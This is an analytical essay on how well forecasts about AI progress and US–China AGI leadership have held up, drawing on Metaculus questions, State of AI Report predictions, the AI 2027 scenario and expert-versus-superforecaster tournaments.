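On 30 May 2023, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* More than 130 people answered, and Metaculus reports a crowd forecast of 83%, with a range of 72% to 90%. The question resolved Yes on 28 May 2024, nineteen months before the deadline. With that outcome, a forecast of 83% has a Brier score of 0.03.

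The criteria seem to have depended on a laboratory's training compute. A related question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, listed the frontier laboratories of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It added that Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and the Russian company Yandex would qualify if they increased their training compute about tenfold. By that standard, a laboratory could count as a frontier laboratory without building a model as good as the leaders' models.

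Two similar questions also suggest a low bar. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (Wildeford, 2023) had a forecast of 85% and resolved Yes within about four months. This was probably because of Falcon 180B, a very large model, though weaker than GPT-4, that a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released the same day. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) had a forecast of 81% and resolved Yes after five weeks.

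The crowd was right on all three questions, but they overlap so much that they provide little more evidence than one would. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Grading the crowd in mid-2024 on just the questions resolved by then would therefore have overstated the accuracy of forecasters who expect things to happen.

How well does this question stand in for AGI? One way to tell is to ask how much the answer should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives China a 20% chance of building AGI first. She thinks that a Chinese frontier laboratory before 2026 was 99% likely if China is going to win and 90% likely if it isn't. After a Yes, her estimate for China becomes

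(0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 22%.

A No answer would have cut the probability that China builds AGI first to about 2%, but a Yes would have been only weak evidence that China was ahead.

### The top of a leaderboard

The State of AI Report's leaderboard prediction, released in October 2025, is more relevant. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened it to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The full version named LMArena (now Arena) and Artificial Analysis as examples of major leaderboards.

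Before the result was known, State of AI said that to count, the model had to come first on a widely followed ranking of broad ability and stay visibly ahead after routine updates. Winning on a narrow task would not be enough.

In October 2026, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had ranked first on Arena's web development leaderboard in July. The grader conceded that this was a lead on one task and "not overall or sustained model supremacy". The earlier explanation had ruled out that kind of win, so by the published standard the prediction was a miss, or at best partly right. In the essay that launched the same edition, *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) described the frontier as a race between three American-owned companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

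The Polymarket market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* leaves less room for lenient judging. It counts only the overall text ranking on Arena, so K3's first place in web development would not have been enough. The Chinese model must score higher than every other model when the ranking is checked, and a tie doesn't count.

A Chinese model leading a broad ranking for several months would be meaningful evidence about which country will build AGI first. If the forecaster who gives China a 20% chance thought this was 60% likely if China wins and 30% likely if it doesn't, she should raise her forecast to 33%. First place in a web development ranking might be 50% likely if China wins and 45% likely if it doesn't, which would raise her forecast only to 22%.

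The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a strict success rate of 48%, but nobody can tell whether it is good, because the predictions came without probabilities to show how likely each one was thought to be. Some of the misses were right but early. A 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China did not come true within its year, but such access has been central to the dispute since 2022. A 2021 prediction that Anthropic would become a third pole of AGI research within a year was also early.

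One of the nine new predictions appears on the public list only as "AGI 2027", with no criteria. A more useful one comes from Sentinel, a forecasting team, which gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. The deadline is near, and an outside organisation calculates the score. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in April 2026, so a Yes would mean that China had reached roughly that level within eleven months, while a No would be evidence that the gap had grown.

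### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that makes far more detailed claims. It follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, almost month by month. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then begins to merge its companies' research and gather their chips at one enormous site. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By that autumn DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain still reaches superhuman AI first.

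In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of their numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026 they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

The average hides large differences:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%.
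- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June.
- AI sped up AI research less than expected, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The overall figure also depends on how they averaged the results. They grouped the predictions by subject, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75% even on the February data. Growth in the length of programming task that AI can handle was on schedule compared with their model, but a third too slow compared with a graph they had published by mistake. They graded their own predictions, but they released the full list with the results, so others can check the grading.

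At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for slower growth in compute and staff, and put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In the bell-curve model, if AGI is four years away instead of two, the leader's chance of building it first falls from 80% to 72%.

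The predictions about China are for mid-2026, after the period the authors graded, but they can be compared with later estimates. China had 10% to 11% of the world's AI compute in October 2026, close to the predicted 12%. The best DeepSeek model was about eight months behind in April, compared with the predicted six. Both predictions were good, but they didn't depart far from existing conditions. When the scenario came out, China already had about 15% of AI supercomputer performance, and its average delay since 2023 was seven months. A forecast of no change would have been slightly less accurate on compute and slightly more accurate on the delay.

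The bolder claims have been less accurate or can't be judged yet. The main Chinese laboratories still compete with one another, and there is no public sign of the predicted merger. The theft isn't predicted to happen until February 2027.

### Ninety-five old predictions

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for much longer than they have been predicting which country will build it first. The best-known study of the track record of these date predictions is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a literature search that found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which were about when it would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year to which they gave a 50% chance.

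The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, though a third clustered 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had read the 62 predictions with that label as coming from experts and the other 33 as coming from non-experts. As a result, Hans Moravec and Ray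 Kurzweil were counted in both groups, and Ben Goertzel was counted as a non-expert.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared the groups again, this time by occupation. They no longer looked alike, though some were very small. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people outside AGI, AI and futurism.

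AI Impacts (2015) had already removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the data. In its version, the median date given since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People probably choose to work on AGI partly because they think it is near, so it is hard to tell how far their earlier dates reflect knowledge rather than the optimism that led them to the field. Dates from surveys were also about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, presumably because people with a surprising date are keener to announce it.

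*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still cites Armstrong and Sotala for the claim that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable, a mistaken finding that had already been corrected.

Even with clean data, the study would be better evidence of disagreement than of accuracy. Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, and all of them were too early, because a date that is too late can't fail until AGI exists. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the disagreement holds up better. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, and people who predict AGI get none. Experts are also better at predicting "grind", work that needs only time and money, than at predicting insights. John McCarthy had successfully applied much the same distinction to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

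### Experts and generalists since 2022

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but forecasts of AI benchmark results can. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

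On AI both did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models actually achieved:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
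| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.50 and the superforecasters 0.77. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

A later panel also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast for reaching 33% was still four years too late, but the test was small and its results noisy.

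A third group did much better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025, in a survey run by the website AI Digest:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
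| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and most had some experience in AI. They had volunteered through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one, combined with the fastest growth many of them assumed, would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

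People who expected AGI by 2030 forecast the next year's benchmark results no more accurately than people who expected it later, so a good record on those forecasts is weak evidence about who is right on the date of AGI. Ajeya Cotra ranked third of 421 forecasters, although her 2020 forecast now looks about two decades too late.

Specialists have somewhat better judgement than generalists about AI, but no clear advantage on other subjects. The old predictions that failed were too early, whereas since 2022 forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. If they are still doing so, AGI is closer than they think, and a seven-month lead matters more to the United States. This is only an inference, because none of these studies tested anyone on which country would lead.

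### Judging a new claim

These questions are useful when someone says that a particular country will be first:

- What exactly has to happen, and who decides whether it has?
- Is there a deadline?
- Is there a probability?
- Would a person who assumed that nothing will change say the same?
- How have the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe it?
- What result in the next year should change the speaker's mind?

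At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin estimated that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, in effect giving American companies a more than 80% chance of staying ahead.

Unlike most executives, he gave a probability. His 20% would score 0.04 if no Chinese company got ahead and 0.64 if one did. His deadline is less precise, since it could mean January 2029 or January 2031. His motives are as mixed as those of the other executives at the summit, and one remark is not enough to establish a track record. He also predicted that the existing order would last, so being right would not be strong evidence of skill.

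The main weakness of Lin's forecast is that "surpass" can be judged by different standards. Kimi K3 surpassed both American companies in July by the standard that the State of AI Report applied in October, so by that standard Lin was wrong within six months. That result doesn't count under Polymarket's standard. Lin could make the claim gradable by giving a 20% chance that a Chinese company's model will lead both Arena's overall text ranking and the Artificial Analysis index for three months in a row before January 2031. Sentinel's question would give him an early check, because he should probably raise his 20% if a Chinese model scored 160 well before March 2027.
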